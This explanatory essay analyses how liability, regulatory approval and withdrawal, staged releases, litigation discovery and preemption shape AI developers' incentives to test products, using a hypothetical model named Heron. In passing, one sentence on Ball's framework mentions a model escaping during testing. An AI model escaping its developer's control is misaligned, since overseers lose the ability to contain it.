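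An unregulated firm in this model earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it skips the tests, releases at once and never withdraws. Liability changes that by charging the firm for as long as a bad product stays on sale. A regulator with the power to withdraw products also gives the firm a reason to test, even if the firm never pays for harm, because the regulator might immediately withdraw a product released on weak evidence. If both rules lead to withdrawal at the same point, the firm gives up on testing sooner under liability because liability makes the product less profitable.

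The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, full liability is enough. If a little does, the regulator should control approval and withdrawal, with some liability to stop the firm from testing unpromising products for too long in the hope of a lucky result. If a lot does, the firm already has too little reason to develop the product, so the regulator should drop liability, approve earlier and withdraw later. Henry and colleagues place most consumer products at the low end, drugs at the high end and aircraft in between. Heron could belong at either end, depending on whether it mostly serves paying businesses or volunteers who repair free software.

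Several of the paper's assumptions fit AI badly. The paper assumes that all test results are public, that the firm can pay whatever it owes and that the product stays the same, but AI developers keep many results private, may be unable to pay for a disaster and often update their models. It also assumes that harm builds up gradually, which gives the regulator time to react. The paper notes that if the harm came as one large accident, the threat of liability would no longer lead the firm to withdraw the product in time. It further assumes that withdrawal ends the harm, which is true of a drug but not of an AI model that criminals have copied.

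### How withdrawal changes the decision to release

Suppose Heron would bring society a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 900 if it is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is safe, release is justified when *100p > 900(1 − p)*, so *p* must be above 90%. If the authority could withdraw a dangerous Heron early enough to limit the loss to 300, the condition would be *100p > 300(1 − p)*, and *p* would only have to be above 75%.

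| If Heron is dangerous | Average loss | Confidence needed | Expected result at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it | 900 | 90% | Loss of 100 |
| The authority withdraws it in time in half of cases | 600 | 86% | Loss of 40 |
| The authority always withdraws it in time | 300 | 75% | Gain of 20 |

If the developer publishes Heron's weights, the threshold stays at 90% whatever powers the authority has, because nobody can recall the copies. The same applies if thieves are likely to take the weights soon after release. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the threshold depends largely on how quickly the authority hears about problems, so prompt incident reports could justify releasing the model on weaker test results.

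In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) reach a similar conclusion about regulation in general. An authority should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and to be hard enough to undo later. They warn that firms may make undoing it harder on purpose, and describe how Facebook began integrating its systems with WhatsApp's after buying the company, which would make a break-up harder. Heron's developer could do something similar by building the model into software that hospitals can't easily replace.

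They also find that the threat of a later reversal can stop a firm from starting a worthwhile project. In some cases a regulator does better to promise in advance not to reconsider, although that promise would be risky for a model whose dangers may take months to appear.

### Starting with a small release

Henry and colleagues assume that everyone agrees about the risk, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability then works badly because optimistic developers expect to pay little. A tax set in advance could correct for their optimism if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But optimistic developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

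One paper proposes that when the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator should limit the first release to a small group of users, see what happens, and then either allow a full release or order the model's withdrawal. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes. When the proposal was first presented, many people thought it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks. The paper now cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

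A small release can be worthwhile even when a full one is not. Suppose that giving Heron to a tenth of its users would reveal for certain whether it is dangerous and, if it is, would cause a tenth of the limited loss, or 30. If a short delay does no harm, the small release is worthwhile whenever the developer is more than 23% confident that Heron is safe.

But a small release is good evidence of later use only if the first users resemble the later ones. If one user in a million is a criminal planning an attack, a random group of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a group of vetted security firms has almost no chance. A small release would reveal much more about whether Heron misbehaves on ordinary tasks than about what criminals would do with it.

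The paper also measures success by society's beliefs about the risk, so the optimistic developer is wrong by assumption. If the developer is right, the small release only causes delay. If the release can't be reversed, the best policy has no trial stage, and the regulator has to either allow or forbid the model.

### When fines discourage investigation

A company has limited staff and computing power, so using more of them to look for dangers leaves less for building the product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models this choice. The regulator acts only after the product is on sale. It can investigate, ban the product or allow it, but it can impose a fine only if somebody has proved the harm. The model shows that a company has no reason to look for harm under any set of fines, bans and investigation budgets that leads the regulator to make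 the best decisions.

Suppose Heron would earn its developer $100 million. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator leaves Heron on the market while the harm is unknown. Evidence of harm could then only bring the developer a fine, so the developer doesn't investigate. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans Heron unless somebody shows that the actual harm is small enough. The developer has no reason to investigate in this case either, because the fines that give the regulator the right incentive to investigate take the whole $100 million.

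A government could restore the incentive by keeping the ban but lowering the fine to, say, $60 million. The developer would then keep $40 million if it showed that the harm was tolerable, and nothing otherwise. Figueroa and colleagues find that this can work only if the expected harm is greater than the benefit to consumers. The regulator also has to investigate less than it ideally should, so that the developer can't count on it to find the evidence.

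The drawback is that the regulator will ban some products that should have stayed on the market. In the paper's numerical example, a product is worth 2 to society, including 1 to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources looking for harm, but the losses from the bad decisions needed to make it do so would outweigh the benefit, so under the best available policy it spends nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, accepting some bad decisions becomes worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%.

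Licensing comes close to the extreme case in which a firm earns nothing without evidence. In that extreme case, the firm spends more on investigation than is best for society.

Competition makes each firm investigate harm less. In another of the paper's examples, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. If two firms compete and the one that invests more in development is very likely to win, neither spends anything on investigation. If luck matters more, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one finds evidence is 52%. The paper mentions that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it and later disbanded the team. That fits the model, though it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

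The result applies best to products that a firm can't easily change, such as asbestos. Heron's developer can often repair a weakness once it finds one, and under strict liability it would save money by doing so. Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability can give firms good reason to learn about risks they can reduce. Fines are therefore most likely to discourage research into dangers that the developer doesn't know how to fix.

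### What lawsuits bring out

If a US lawsuit survives the defendant's early attempts to have it dismissed, it normally reaches discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. A plaintiff may therefore get internal emails in which staff argued about what to send a licensing authority, which itself mostly sees what the applicant sends it.

Discovery in lawsuits has revealed a great deal about some products. A West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont in 1999, and his lawyer obtained documents showing that DuPont had studied the toxicity of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, for decades. The lawyer sent evidence to the EPA, which accused DuPont of withholding results it was legally required to report. DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's case. A separate settlement with local residents paid for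 a health study of about 69,000 people, and by 2012 a panel of epidemiologists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases. Both the documents and the panel's findings came out long after people had started drinking the chemical.

The same prospect gives companies a reason to write less down. In its 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, a federal court described the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. For years, Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless the employees chose to keep them.

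Evidence that companies avoid the research altogether is harder to find. Wendy Wagner argued that makers of toxic products had avoided it. In lawsuits against Meta, US school districts allege that the company stopped a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Figueroa and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI, but many of them may lack the money or interest.

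On this evidence, lawsuits clearly uncover documents and probably discourage some record-keeping. It is uncertain how much testing they prevent, partly because discovery can't produce results from tests nobody ran. DuPont studied its chemical, so the risk of a lawsuit doesn't always stop research. Anthropic also searched its own logs in July 2026 and published what it found, though companies may become more cautious now that California has sued OpenAI.

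The details of the law can strengthen or weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. Henry and colleagues observe that lawsuits over drugs rarely succeed unless the company withheld information. With the painkiller Vioxx, Merck's warnings to doctors lagged behind what it had learned about heart risks. If companies are liable mainly for dangers they knew about, they have a reason to report what they find but also a reason not to look. British law allows a manufacturer to argue that no producer could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Strictly, that defence depends on what a producer could have found, not on what this one knew, so skipping a standard test shouldn't help. But when few people outside the industry can study a technology, companies partly determine how much scientific knowledge there is.

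Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless, because defendants might otherwise put off repairs. Courts often don't apply this rule to the investigation that led to the repair. If Heron's developer retrained the model after the hospital attack, the patient probably couldn't use the retraining to prove negligence, but might well obtain the report that recommended it.

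Much of what lawsuits uncover stays private. Courts often let companies keep documents confidential, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that most tort cases are dismissed or settled, usually before a court has established the facts.

### Whether approval should block later lawsuits

If a regulator has approved Heron, its developer may argue that nobody should be able to sue over a decision the government has already made. In the United States, this dispute is usually about preemption, where federal law overrides state law, because most injury claims arise under state law.

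The Supreme Court has ruled differently for different products on whether FDA approval blocks a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Court held 8 to 1 that the FDA's approval of the catheter blocked the lawsuit, because a 1976 law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Court held 6 to 3 that FDA approval of the drug's label did not block the claim, because Congress had passed no similar provision for drugs and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency.

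The *Wyeth* majority also argued that lawsuits could uncover hazards the FDA had missed, because the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. In *Riegel*, the Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for premarket approval. The Court had earlier allowed lawsuits over a pacemaker that went through a different process, in which reviews took about 20 hours. By that reasoning, a licence granted after months of testing would be a better reason to block lawsuits than one granted because an agency had missed its deadline.

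The Court returned to the issue on June 25, 2026, in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. The central question was who decides what a pesticide label says, according to Johnson's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the Court blocked thousands of state lawsuits because the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning. The ruling covers claims that Monsanto failed to warn consumers on the label, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks* (2026). Earlier Roundup lawsuits had made public internal emails about Monsanto's role in safety research. Claims dismissed at the start never reach discovery, so rulings like this one can also cut off a source of evidence.

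Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, work out when approval should block lawsuits if both regulators and courts make mistakes. Approval should end liability if society gains from the product even when its maker takes too few precautions. For example, if Heron brings $500 million of benefits and would cause $300 million of expected harm without proper precautions, approval should block lawsuits. If the expected harm were $800 million, approval should only reduce the damages. They suggest that blocking lawsuits may be efficient for vaccines and other medicines but not for aircraft safety.

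Henry and colleagues, who would also drop liability for some products, report mixed evidence on whether lawsuits discourage innovation. One study found that greater liability risk for medical implants reduced innovation higher up the supply chain, but some earlier research reached different conclusions.

Both models leave out legal discovery. In Henry's model, information after release arrives at the same speed with or without liability, so blocking lawsuits doesn't deprive society of evidence. If lawsuits are one of the main ways to learn what a developer knew, the case for blocking them is weaker than it appears in either model.

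### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Dean Ball's private governance framework would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accepted inspection. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued in tort for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

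Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. A person who is cheated over the telephone can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make AI developers pay for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. The comparison is weaker for Heron, because its developer can train it to refuse criminal requests and can monitor how customers use it. Ball acknowledges that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

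The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing. If a private organisation ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer the organisation had certified would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier.

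Ball's exchange would probably produce more evidence before release. Auditors could see Heron's tests before anyone was hurt, and developers could share safety research through the certifier with less risk of breaking antitrust law. But the patient injured in the hospital attack would lose the ordinary negligence claim, because a gang had misused the model, and would have to show something like gross negligence to get around the protection. The proof might be in the developer's files, but a federal court would normally dismiss the case before discovery unless the patient already had enough facts to make the claim plausible.

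One version of the proposal would limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage. Ball points out that estimating damage is difficult without a lawsuit, so a neutral third party would have to do it. Another version would replace full protection with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove. That would let more lawsuits proceed and so preserve more discovery, but Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

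Congress made a broader exchange for vaccines in 1986. It restricted lawsuits against manufacturers, but set up a compensation fund and required doctors to report certain injuries. In 1999, after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants, health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine, and its manufacturer soon withdrew it. Trials before approval had found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to establish the danger. Ball's outline contains no compensation fund and largely lets the private organisations decide which incidents developers must report.
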